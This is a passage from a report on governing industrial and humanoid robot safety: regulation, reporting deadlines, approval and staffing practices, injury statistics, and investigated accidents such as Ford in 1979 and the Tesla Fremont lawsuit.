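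Opinions differ on how much protection workers have lost. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the removal of machinery from the Act's direct scope deeply concerning, since workers can die when AI that protects them fails. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but that the result depends on the delegated acts. EUROGIP's reading fits the manufacturer's duties better than the user's, because the Commission has not been instructed to reproduce Article 26.

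An older law, Directive 2009/104/EC on work equipment, covers part of that gap. It requires employers to inspect certain equipment after installation and again after accidents, modifications or long idle periods. Only designated workers may repair equipment that poses a specific risk. Equipment must also be dismantled safely, with particular attention to the manufacturer's instructions. The directive predates AI controllers and does not require anyone to have the authority to override one.

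### Deadlines for outside reports

In the United States, OSHA's recordkeeping rules set the deadlines for reporting injuries to workers. A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report crashes of driverless vehicles. The table gives NHTSA's deadlines as amended in June 2025.

| Event | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
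|---|---|---|
| Work-related death | Employer to OSHA | 8 hours |
| Work-related hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Employer to OSHA | 24 hours |
| Driverless-vehicle crash with a death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | Named company to NHTSA | 5 days |
| Less serious reportable crash of a driverless vehicle | Named company to NHTSA | Monthly |
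| Death linked to a high-risk AI system | Provider to the national authority | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure linked to such a system | Provider to the national authority | 2 days |
| Most other serious incidents linked to such a system | Provider to the national authority | 15 days |

The AI Act's reporting deadlines are maximums, and the provider may have to report sooner. They will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027 or August 2028. Delegated acts will govern machinery and may state the deadlines differently.

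OSHA's reporting deadline runs from the time the employer or any of its agents learns of a reportable event, so it can start before any manager knows of the injury. If a shift supervisor hears of an amputation at 2 a.m., the company may have until 2 a.m. the next day to report it, even if the supervisor has told no one else.

After a serious incident, the AI Act also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A manufacturer that replaces the model overnight to get a customer's robots working again could breach this rule.

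All the events in the table involve actual harm, a crash or serious disruption. If a robot arm drops during dismantling and narrowly misses the crew, none of these deadlines applies. The company may learn more from that event than from a minor crash, but it has to decide for itself whom to tell.

### Senior approval before fielding

Commercial robot rules require assessments and tests, but not a senior executive's signature before the robot starts work. By contrast, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve before development, and the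 under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve before fielding.

The officials must be satisfied, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and that tests show the system working as intended in realistic conditions. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, mission or environment fundamentally alter the potential for failure or unintended engagements. A company could use the same test to decide when a new AI controller needs fresh approval.

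The directive exempts several categories, including some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Both approvals concern a weapon's entry into service, so the directive offers no model for approving its retirement.

### Where the board comes in

None of these rules specifies when a company must report a robot-safety issue to its board. ISO's list of interested parties includes manufacturers and trade unions but not directors. OSHA places its duties on the employer and lets the company decide how to report safety issues internally. Directive 3000.09 names senior decision-makers by job title, but they are government officials.

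Article 17 of the AI Act comes closest to a rule on reporting to boards. It requires the provider's quality-management system to include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Because Article 17 is on the Omnibus's list, a similar requirement should apply to manufacturers of machinery with high-risk AI by August 2028. The requirement does not cover companies that only use the robots, and it does not specify which events management must report to the board.

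EU law requires more of company boards in cybersecurity than in robot safety. Under the NIS2 Directive of 2022, the management bodies of covered companies, which include many machinery manufacturers, must approve cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation. The Machinery Regulation does not require them to approve how staff stop or dismantle a robot. General company law may still require directors to keep themselves informed, as courts in Delaware have held, but it does not specify which robot events must be reported to them or by when.

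## How companies approve, staff and supervise robots now

Companies mostly decide for themselves who approves a robot and who hears about its failures. Manufacturers describe new safety features at length and their customers announce pilot projects, but figures on how often a person has to step in are hard to find. Seven driverless-car companies gave more detail in early 2026, when a US senator questioned them about their remote staff.

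### Approving a humanoid for factory work

BMW evaluates a supplier's humanoid in laboratory tests on real production tasks, then in a first plant trial, and finally in a full pilot. Its Center of Competence for Physical AI in Production coordinates the work, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Deploys Humanoid Robots in Europe for the First Time* (2026). The first trial at Leipzig began in December 2025, and BMW scheduled a broader test for April 2026 and the full pilot for the summer. The plant is testing AEON, a wheeled humanoid from the Swiss firm Hexagon, in battery assembly and component manufacturing. BMW is assessing it for repetitive, physically demanding and safety-critical work, according to Sowetan's *BMW pilots humanoid robots at Leipzig production plant* (2026). By June, BMW was expanding its humanoid tests at Leipzig and Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid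 Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026).

BMW's stages don't show who may approve the move from one to the next, or what results the robot must achieve first. With an ordinary arm, the integrator validates the cell and the employer verifies the acceptance test. In a humanoid pilot, the supplier, the carmaker's central team and the plant's managers could all plausibly claim the decision. A company that copies BMW's stages would need to name one person for each approval.

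The published results of the earlier Spartanburg pilot mostly concern output. Over ten months in 2025, a Figure 02 humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. BMWBLOG reports about 1,250 operating hours, but ten-hour weekday shifts over ten months would total roughly 2,100. Charging, faults and human intervention could each explain part of the difference, and a safety manager would want to know how much each contributed. The robot's maker, Figure AI, later became involved in a dispute over internal safety warnings.

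Companies may also be able to train robots for new tasks faster than they can review the safety risks. Twenty demonstrations are enough to train AEON to work autonomously, according to BMWBLOG's *Inside BMW's Humanoid Robot Reveal* (2026). Under ISO's definition of a robot application, each new task could require reviewing the risk assessment again.

### Why Digit works behind a barrier

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries boxes and bins in warehouses and factories. The company told a US Senate committee that its customers, including Amazon, Schaeffler and Toyota, use robots for material handling "alongside human coworkers", but every Digit in the field works behind physical barriers.

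Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the safety controls on its Digit robot. The third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if it lost communication with the controller, which created a new hazard. The next version carried its own safety computer, separate from the main control system, and had a category 1 stop. Customers' staff also got a control pendant to intervene on site. Agility concluded that these measures still couldn't guarantee the safety of people nearby.

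In March 2025, Agility Robotics rated the safety computer's functions at performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The grade applies to a safety function, such as the command to stop, and doesn't mean the robot will stay upright.

An Agility interviewee explained in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the barriers are about waist high. They stop people from walking in, but a robot as tall as an adult could topple over one, so the distance between the robot and the barrier matters as much as the barrier.

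Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and designed it to work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sensors and an AI system detect people, and the robot can move around them, stop or sit down. A separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone comes too close, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Sitting down makes sense for a 129 kg robot because a fall that lowered its centre of mass by 0.8 m would release about 1,000 joules, nearly twice as much as the same fall by a 70 kg humanoid.

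Agility's chief technology officer contrasts these graded responses with a robot that shuts off abruptly and needs a restart, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Fewer shutdowns would mean fewer falls, but a named person would also decide less often whether the robot may resume, because the software would make that decision many times a day. Whoever approves the robot for work would in effect approve those restarts in advance.

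The separate controller can respond only to people whom the detection system finds. That system uses AI and runs on a safety computer from the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia presents Agility's adoption of the product as a sign that the industry is ready for a shared foundation, but Nvidia profits from sales of it. According to Mint, an Nvidia executive told the Wall Street Journal that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often. More communication may give the safety brain better information, but it also makes it harder to show that a fault in one brain cannot affect the other.

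Agility's statements about its progress have varied. Tech Briefs reported that Melonee Wise, speaking for the company at a trade show, said there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids, meaning ones that can safely share a space with people. In the McKinsey interview, Agility claimed to have solved the problem. Yet the company was still assembling its safety case when it launched Digit 5. Agility and Nvidia plan to check the safety software in Nvidia's inspection laboratory before final third-party certification, according to Controls, Drives & Automation. Because Nvidia supplies the computer and runs the laboratory, the outside certifier's verdict will carry more weight than the laboratory's check. Early customers will get Digit 5 in the first half of 2027.

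Until then, its safety near people is only the maker's claim, and so is Neura's controlled collapse. A buyer would need to know how often the detector misses a person, how long the robot takes to sit while carrying a load, and what happens if a leg fails on the way down. Humanoid makers told the Journal that they were unaware of any serious injuries or deaths. That is weak evidence that humanoids are safe on open floors, because few are at work and many of those are surrounded by barriers.

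### Twelve robots and two people

Research on humanoid safety has focused more on the machines than on the people who run them. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety. Staffing was not one of its four main topics.

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where two people supervise twelve robots at once. An AI controller runs the robots, which practise tasks such as inserting test tubes. People correct the robots' mistakes, and the corrections become training data for the next version of the controller.

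The floor operator walks among the robots and watches for trouble. When a robot is about to fail, the operator presses a key on a portable keyboard to request a takeover. The operator also puts the objects back in place between attempts. The teleoperator uses a virtual-reality headset at a remote station to take control of whichever robot needs help. A second AI model, which learns from the floor operator's past decisions, can also request takeovers.

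Training a teleoperator often takes weeks or months, because the controller learns from the teleoperator's movements and habits. For example, the teleoperator must slow down at the right moment when inserting a tube. Zhai and colleagues say that splitting the duties between a teleoperator and a floor operator makes training simpler, but their description of the floor operator's job gives no training time. The floor operator is the one who reaches into the robots' workspace, so a company that splits the duties this way should not treat the job as unskilled.

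After training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts on four tasks and worked 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as before. The study measured improvement per unit of human labour and time. It shows that two people can train twelve robots efficiently, but it did not test whether the two people would notice a hazard in time.

Simple arithmetic shows where the arrangement could come under strain. Suppose each robot needs the teleoperator 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the twelve need help at once is:

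1 − 0.95¹² − 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.12

At any moment, then, there would be a 12% chance that at least one robot was waiting. Similarly, if each robot needs a 30-second reset every six minutes, the resets leave the floor operator no time to watch the robots. Even with time to spare, people who mostly watch machines are prone to lapses of attention.

The takeover key is not an emergency stop, because its signal passes through networked software before it reaches the robot. During a reset, software locks the robot while the floor operator handles the objects, but this does not isolate the robot from its power. The published rule for changing a robot's state also lists takeover ahead of reset, with no condition that keeps the robot still while someone is within reach. The software may include such a condition, but anyone copying the design should check. The two roles also leave open who repairs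 a robot, locks off its power, covers breaks and can refuse a restart.

### What driverless-car companies disclose

Driverless-car companies employ remote staff to help vehicles in confusing situations, such as an unusual road closure. In February 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked seven companies about this work. The table combines their replies with later figures from the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delays in the table are for one-way transmission.

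| Company | Where remote staff work | What they may do | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Advise a truck | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest or approve a driving choice | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | Approve or suggest a path | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
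| Tesla | Texas, California | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Advise; a US team can also prompt a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Advise or suggest a path | Worst case 333 |

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. The vehicles made more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 trips per agent-hour. These are rough estimates, since Waymo treats its actual ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. The Shanghai laboratory has one person for every six robots, but this is hard to compare with Waymo's ratio because Waymo's agents answer requests and do not watch the vehicles continuously.

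The delays in the table exclude the time a person needs to understand the scene and reply. At Waymo, the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The extra tenth of a second from the Philippines, which the senator's report criticises, matters little in an exchange of that length. The report also cites research on remote driving which suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous, but of the seven companies, only Tesla reported that its staff may take direct control of a vehicle. Tesla gave no figure for delay.

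All seven companies said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. However, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The case shows that a vehicle's checks can fail to catch a human error, but one case does not establish how often this happens.

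None of the companies disclosed how often its staff intervene. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles had fallen from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Because these figures are shares, the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen. Motional also reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo and May Mobility declined to discuss such events, citing commercial confidentiality.

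If nobody answers a request for help, Waymo's vehicles are supposed to pull over or stop safely. A humanoid holding a load may have no equally safe fallback, so a factory cannot simply adopt Waymo's staffing ratio.

Senator Markey has called for federal oversight of the remote staff who help autonomous vehicles, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also announced plans for a bill covering where these staff are located, their qualifications, transmission delays and reporting.

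### How companies train staff and check their competence

The letters describe how the companies train remote staff. Motional's programme takes about 60 days. May Mobility begins with a multi-day course and tests trainees in simulation, then lets them assist real vehicles under supervision, first on private roads and later on public ones. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. Its software limits agents to the functions they are certified for, and they cannot change those permissions. A factory could use the same method to restrict who can restart a robot.

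Companies also differ in how they handle mistakes and fatigue. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This removes unprepared agents quickly, but it may discourage people from admitting errors. Aurora investigates why an error occurred and forbids retaliation against employees who report safety concerns (Aurora, 2026). Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

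The letters contain much less about technicians, because the senator did not ask about them. Aurora helped launch an apprenticeship with On the Road Garage, a workforce group in Dallas. It gives participants practical training in advanced diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair, and they can work towards industry credentials. Aurora does not mention dismantling, but its description is short and may leave out parts of the course.

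Robot manufacturers and trade associations also offer courses, but a maintenance certificate may not cover dismantling. Before retiring a robot, an owner could ask whether the technician has practised supporting an arm, unloading its springs and removing its battery, and who assessed the work.

### Retirement and reports to directors

Companies may have to retire humanoid robots sooner than industrial arms. Agility launched its humanoid, Digit, in 2020 and expects to sell the fifth generation in 2027, so a robot used in a pilot could be obsolete within a few years. Agility's account of its safety work covers design, deployment and monitoring for AI faults, but not how a customer should take a Digit out of service. The company may give customers these instructions privately.

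The same account does not cover what Agility's directors learn about safety. Among the driverless-car companies, Aurora says employees can report concerns to its Safety Organization, which tracks them until they are resolved. Aurora also has escalation procedures but did not provide a copy, and Waymo and May Mobility withheld their internal procedures as confidential. The senator asked for escalation procedures but did not ask specifically about directors, so boards may receive reports that the companies did not mention.

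Agility plans to go public through a merger, according to GeekWire. Investors could then ask which stops, falls and injuries management must report to the board, and how quickly.

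## Accident records and investigated injuries to technicians

Companies publish little about injuries to the people who service their robots. Most of the evidence comes from government records, lawsuits and investigations of a few deaths. The records show roughly how many people robots kill and which tasks recur in accidents, but they contain almost nothing about dismantling robots. The closest documented case is a lawsuit over a robot arm at a Tesla factory.

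### Counting deaths

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles a census of fatal work injuries from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, government investigations and other sources. The census had no separate code for robots, so for *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched its short case descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided". He read the matches to confirm that a robot had played a part, and found 41 deaths in 26 years.

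Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the worker. However, a brief description may not distinguish an arm driven by its motors from one that fell when a brake released, so the figure is poor evidence that stored energy rarely kills workers.

Maintenance appears in 24 of the 41 descriptions. Layne could identify the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These tasks interrupt production only briefly, so a worker may see no reason to lock the robot off. Layne doesn't break down the other five cases, so it is unclear whether any involved dismantling.

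The share of deaths that involve maintenance appears to have risen between the two halves of the period.

| | 1992–2004 | 2005–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 19 | 22 |
| Description mentions maintenance | 8 (42%) | 16 (73%) |
| Description names the type of robot | 10 (53%) | 20 (91%) |

Better recording could explain the whole apparent rise in maintenance deaths. Every robot has a type, so the increase in mentions of robot type in the last row must come from fuller descriptions, and mentions of maintenance and of robot type both exactly doubled. From 2011 the census allowed much longer descriptions, and Layne considers this a possible cause, along with growing attention to robot safety. Comparing the years before and after 2011 would be a cleaner test, because six years of the second half still had the shorter descriptions, but Layne does not give those figures.

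The numbers are also small. Fisher's exact test shows that if the true share of maintenance deaths had stayed constant, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 6% of the time. Maintenance was under way in at least 59% of the deaths, and perhaps in many more, but there is no good evidence that its share grew.

Total deaths show no clear rise either. Layne counted seven in the first six years, then nine, nine, seven and nine in successive five-year periods. Over roughly the same years, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot have probably fallen, although Layne did not calculate a rate and worldwide installations are only a rough guide to American factories. *Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million* (Rohrlich, 2025) cites a 2024 study for the claim that robot injuries and deaths have risen steadily. Layne's counts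 do not support that claim for American deaths up to 2017, though he believes his search missed some cases, such as those whose descriptions used the word "manipulator".

### Counting injuries

OSHA's severe injury reports cover accidents in which a worker is hospitalized, has an amputation or loses an eye. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. Sanders and her colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

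Mobile robots were involved in 30% of these accidents, compared with 17% of the deaths in the earlier period Layne studied. The difference could be because mobile robots are now more widely used, or because slow warehouse vehicles often break people's feet but rarely kill them.

The largest set of cases comes from Ohio's state insurance fund for injured workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 robot-related claims. Most injuries were minor, and 85% of the claims involved only medical care or no more than a week off work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

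Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards contributed, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Claims would also have fallen if factories had employed fewer people near robots. Most very large employers do not appear in the data because they insure themselves, so the data probably exclude some of the heaviest users of robots.

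The Ohio study also classified whether the robot had power at the time. The robot was powered in 522 claims and unpowered in 202, and the other 352 descriptions had too little detail to tell. Unpowered robots account for 28% of the claims with a known power state. Those claims include back strains from lifting robot parts, as well as slips and trips, so they cannot all be attributed to falling arms. Crews that dismantle robots face these hazards too, and isolating the robot does not prevent them.

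### What the records leave out

None of these three studies measures how many hours people spend within reach of a robot. Older Swedish figures show why this matters. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) cites a series of 36 robot accidents, of which 14 happened in normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setup.

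Those numbers are almost equal, but a production robot normally spends far more time running than under repair. Suppose, purely for illustration, that repair, programming and setup took up 2% of the robots' hours. The accident rates per hour would then compare as follows:

(15 ÷ 2) ÷ (14 ÷ 98) ≈ 52

Under that assumption, an hour of repair, programming or setup would be about 50 times as dangerous as an hour of production. A company that logged its technicians' hours could replace the assumption with a real figure. The only rate Sanderson and colleagues cite is one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977, which does not account for the time people spent near the robots.

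All three studies also omit near misses, because each starts from an injury or a death. If a balancer jerks an arm upwards and hits nobody, no record of the event exists unless the company keeps one.

Accident records also have no category for decommissioning. If a robot arm falls on someone who is dismantling it, a clerk may code the accident as maintenance or as contact with equipment. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues point out in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that injury data lack a standard code for robots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering such codes when Layne wrote in 2023. They would make robot accidents easier to find, but to distinguish retirement from repair, analysts would still need a separate field for the task. The lack of recorded deaths during robot retirement is therefore not evidence that the work is safe.

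### Early deaths in Michigan and Japan

Investigations and press accounts of individual accidents give more detail about the task, the robot's power and the people who could have stopped it. In January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford factory in Michigan developed a problem, and someone asked Robert Williams, aged 25, to fetch parts by hand. He climbed into a storage rack where the robots were still active, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026). The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. Whoever sent Williams into the rack should have had the vehicles isolated first, but evidently nobody did.

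Six years after Williams's death, federal researchers did not know about it. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), published by the CDC, the US public health agency, describes a death in July 1984 as the first documented case in the country. A safety manager looking for precedents at the time would have found only one American death, although there had been at least two.

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robot arm. Unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it. According to Posch, he then accidentally activated the arm, which was in manual mode, and it crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to use the controls or that opening the fence would stop the robot, so they could not help him until someone shut it down. They may well have had permission to stop the robot, but they lacked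 the training to do it. In a 2021 accident at Tesla's factory in Texas, by contrast, an engineer pinned to a wall by a robot reportedly escaped because a co-worker hit the emergency stop, according to Rohrlich.

Two of the four deaths in Japan that Sanderson and colleagues summarise followed a restart. One worker reactivated a robot before he was fully clear of it. In the other case, someone started a welding robot while a colleague was still inside its working area. A rule that only a named person may restart a robot, and only after checking that everyone is out, addresses both cases.

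The 1984 death in Michigan is the best documented of these early cases. A team from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, visited the plant about a month later. The victim was a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience. He had finished a week-long robot course about three weeks before the accident. His employer had bought the robot second-hand. The installation included a steel "safety pole" meant to limit erratic arm movements.

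The operator entered the working area while the robot was running automatically. He had an air hose and may have wanted to clear scrap metal, which another employee usually did with the robot on hold. The rear of the robot swung round and pinned him against the pole. It stalled but kept pressing on his chest because it had not completed its programmed movement. A colleague found him after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Co-workers tried several times to move the robot with a teach pendant but failed. The director of manufacturing then freed him with a pendant from another robot. The operator died five days later.

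Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the operator's behaviour may have been the major factor, because his training had warned him not to enter. Their description of the plant suggests giving more weight to the conditions there. A 32-inch gap between the interlocked gate and the die-casting machine let anyone walk in without opening the gate. Fellow workers had seen him inside before and cautioned him, but he evidently kept going in. Neither he nor management had recognised that the pole created a place where the robot could crush someone. The company later replaced the rail with a chain-link fence that closed the gaps.

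Rule-breaking also played a smaller role in the injuries covered by surveys from the period. According to the CDC, unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2% of non-fatal robot injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden, and the largest share in both countries happened during programming or repair. A company that responds to accidents mainly by disciplining people who cross a barrier would not address most of these injuries.

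The rescue attempt also shows that a stalled robot can still be dangerous. Workers needed a way to relieve the pressure on the man's chest without relying on a single pendant. ISO's current standard covers moving an arm without drive power, but the people nearby have to learn the method in advance.

### A forklift that restarted by itself

Jams and dirty sensors are dangerous because a robot may restart as soon as someone fixes the problem. In 2015, a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State detected something in its way, stopped and sounded an alarm. A 45-year-old dock coordinator went to clear the obstruction. Investigators believe he was bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the sensor's view, to remove a piece of plastic. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted, and the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

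This forklift restarted without a human decision because its software let it move whenever its path was clear. The manufacturer's instructions required workers to use the emergency stop before removing an obstruction, and state investigators believe the worker had not done so. Schoonover and colleagues recommend writing the manufacturer's requirements into company procedures, with refresher training and spot checks.

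Those measures still rely on a worker to remember an extra step while an alarm is sounding. A stronger design would keep the forklift still after every blocked-path stop until someone pressed a reset button from a place with a clear view of the forks. Production would suffer, since a person would have to respond every time a stray piece of plastic stopped the forklift. Raised forks also need a support to hold them up while anyone works under them.

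Other deaths fit the same pattern. Layne mentions a worker who was on top of a robot looking for maintenance tools when an injection-moulding machine began its cycle automatically. In another case, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the victim. Both machines responded to an ordinary production signal while a person was in the way. Such restarts will become routine with robots that are designed to pause for people and then resume by themselves, such as Digit 5, so their safety depends on whether the sensors can detect someone crouching underneath or behind the machine.

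### The arm that released at Fremont

Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician at Tesla's car factory in Fremont, California, alleges that a robot arm struck him on 22 July 2023. He is suing Tesla and the robot's manufacturer, FANUC, for $51 million. Rohrlich and Manufacturing Dive reported his complaint in 2025, when no court had yet tested its claims.

According to the complaint, the robot had been moved from the Model 3 production line to an area "not designated for such equipment". Hinterdobler was helping an engineer take it apart. The engineer was trying to remove the motor at the robot's base to reach the dress pack, the bundle of cables and hoses that supplies the arm and its tool. The arm "suddenly and without warning released with great force", threw Hinterdobler to the floor and knocked him unconscious. He attributes the force to the arm's own power and a counterbalance weight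 of about 8,000 pounds.

It is unclear whether Tesla was retiring the robot, because someone who wants to reach the dress pack may be planning to repair or reuse the machine. But the job resembled retirement because the robot was no longer in the place for which an integrator would have assessed it, and the workers were removing parts that might have been holding it still.

The accident as described resembles a release of stored energy. Removing the motor may also have removed the joint's brake, and the counterbalance could have added to the force. The figure of 8,000 pounds may refer to the force of a spring or gas balancer, because many complete industrial arms weigh less than that. Either way, a force of that size acting over 10 cm delivers about 3.6 kJ, more than a 200 kg arm section gains by falling 1.5 m.

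The reference to the arm's "own power" could also mean that the motors still had electricity, in which case someone had failed to isolate the robot. If the electrical isolation had worked, the missing protection was a pin, stand or hoist to hold the arm. Hinterdobler's claim against Tesla covers both possibilities, since he alleges that the company failed to ensure that the robot was "safely de-energized, secured, and stable" before he helped with the work.

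Stop-work authority would have been of little use to him once the job had begun, because he could not have known when to call a halt if the arm gave no warning. Before the engineer loosened the motor, somebody needed to check what would hold the joint afterwards. Neither news report names anyone who approved the dismantling. When an engineer and a technician work on a machine together, each can easily assume that the other has made this check, so a company should specify which of them must make it.

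Hinterdobler also alleges that Tesla later introduced new rigging and safety protocols for this robot. Rigging is the equipment, such as slings and hoists, that supports or lifts a load. If the allegation is true, Tesla may have concluded that the arm had lacked proper support. But the changes would be weak evidence of fault, because companies often tighten procedures after a serious accident whatever the cause. US federal courts generally do not admit such changes as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them.

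Video could settle some of these questions, such as whether a hoist was in place and where Hinterdobler was standing. He believes Tesla has footage of the accident and says the company has not let him see it despite several requests.

Hinterdobler alleges that FANUC designed the robot negligently and failed to instruct users properly. He maintains that the workers were handling the robot in a "reasonably foreseeable manner". The claim could help clarify how far a manufacturer must anticipate that a customer's staff will take a robot apart outside its original cell. If FANUC's manual, like ABB's, warns owners to support the arm before removing a motor, the company will presumably rely on that warning. The dispute would then be about whether the warning was clear enough and whether Tesla had passed it on to the people doing the work.

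Hinterdobler filed the suit in a California state court on 22 July 2025, exactly two years after the accident, according to Manufacturing Dive. The case then moved to federal court, on 19 August according to Rohrlich or on 19 September according to Manufacturing Dive. By 22 September neither company had formally answered the allegations, but Tesla's lawyers had sought to have the case dismissed under California's workers' compensation law.

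Workers' compensation pays injured employees without requiring them to prove that their employer was at fault. In return, employees generally give up the right to sue the employer. California's courts have enforced this limit strictly. An appeal court recently applied it even to an employee who alleged that his employer had fraudulently concealed asbestos exposure, according to Risk & Insurance's *California Court Reinforces Workers’ Compensation Exclusivity in Asbestos Exposure Case* (2026).

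If Tesla's argument succeeds, the court may never decide whether the company prepared the robot properly. The claim against FANUC could continue, because the rule protects employers, and Tesla's records and witnesses might still be relevant to it. A settlement could end both claims without any public finding on what held the arm or what should have held it. A lawsuit is therefore a less reliable way to learn how to dismantle a robot safely than an independent investigation like the one NIOSH carried out in 1984.

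The $51 million figure is Hinterdobler's own estimate, and his lawyer says it may change. It includes $1 million for medical costs so far, at least $6 million for future ones, and $30 million for pain and emotional distress. A hoist and an hour of planning would cost a tiny fraction of the medical bills.

### A controller within the robot's reach

In a 2026 demonstration in China, an engineer stood beside a humanoid robot while operating it by remote control. The robot swung a leg at him and he stepped aside. Seconds later it appeared to kick again and knocked the controller out of his hands. He moved away, retrieved the controller and regained control of the robot, according to Khaama Press, which relied on Fox News and videos on social media. No injuries were reported. Neither the developer nor the authorities had announced a cause, which could have been a software fault, a control error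 or something else.

Whatever the cause, the engineer was holding his control device within the robot's reach, so a single movement both endangered him and took away his means of stopping the robot. Similar accidents have happened with older machines. Schoonover and colleagues describe the operator of a demolition robot who wore its wired controller at his waist. As he tried to move the power cable, he bumped the controller against the machine, which moved and pinned him against a wall. In one of the Ohio claims, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

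A teach pendant with an enabling switch avoids part of this problem, because the robot stops when the person lets go. The humanoid's controller apparently did not work that way, since the engineer had to pick it up again to regain control. However, a humanoid that stops automatically when it loses contact with the controller could fall, as an earlier version of Digit did.

A second person with no other task could hold a separate stop on its own channel and stand farther from the robot than the robot's height. The operator should keep the same distance whenever the work allows. None of these accidents tested this arrangement, and a second person can also be slow to react, but it would at least prevent the robot from disabling the only stop with one kick.

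After the robot kicked him, the engineer in China resumed the demonstration, which ended moments later with the robot making a martial-arts bow. He could hardly have had time to find out why it had kicked him. If a rule had separated the authority to stop the robot from the authority to restart it, he could have stopped it himself but would have needed someone else's approval to continue, and that person would have wanted to see the logs first.

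## Inquiries into how warnings travelled inside companies

Anyone who approves a restart can judge only by what colleagues have passed on. Accident records seldom show how such information moved through a company. Inquiries into two driverless-car crashes show more, and in a lawsuit over humanoid robots, a dismissed employee gives his own account of what happened to his warnings.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

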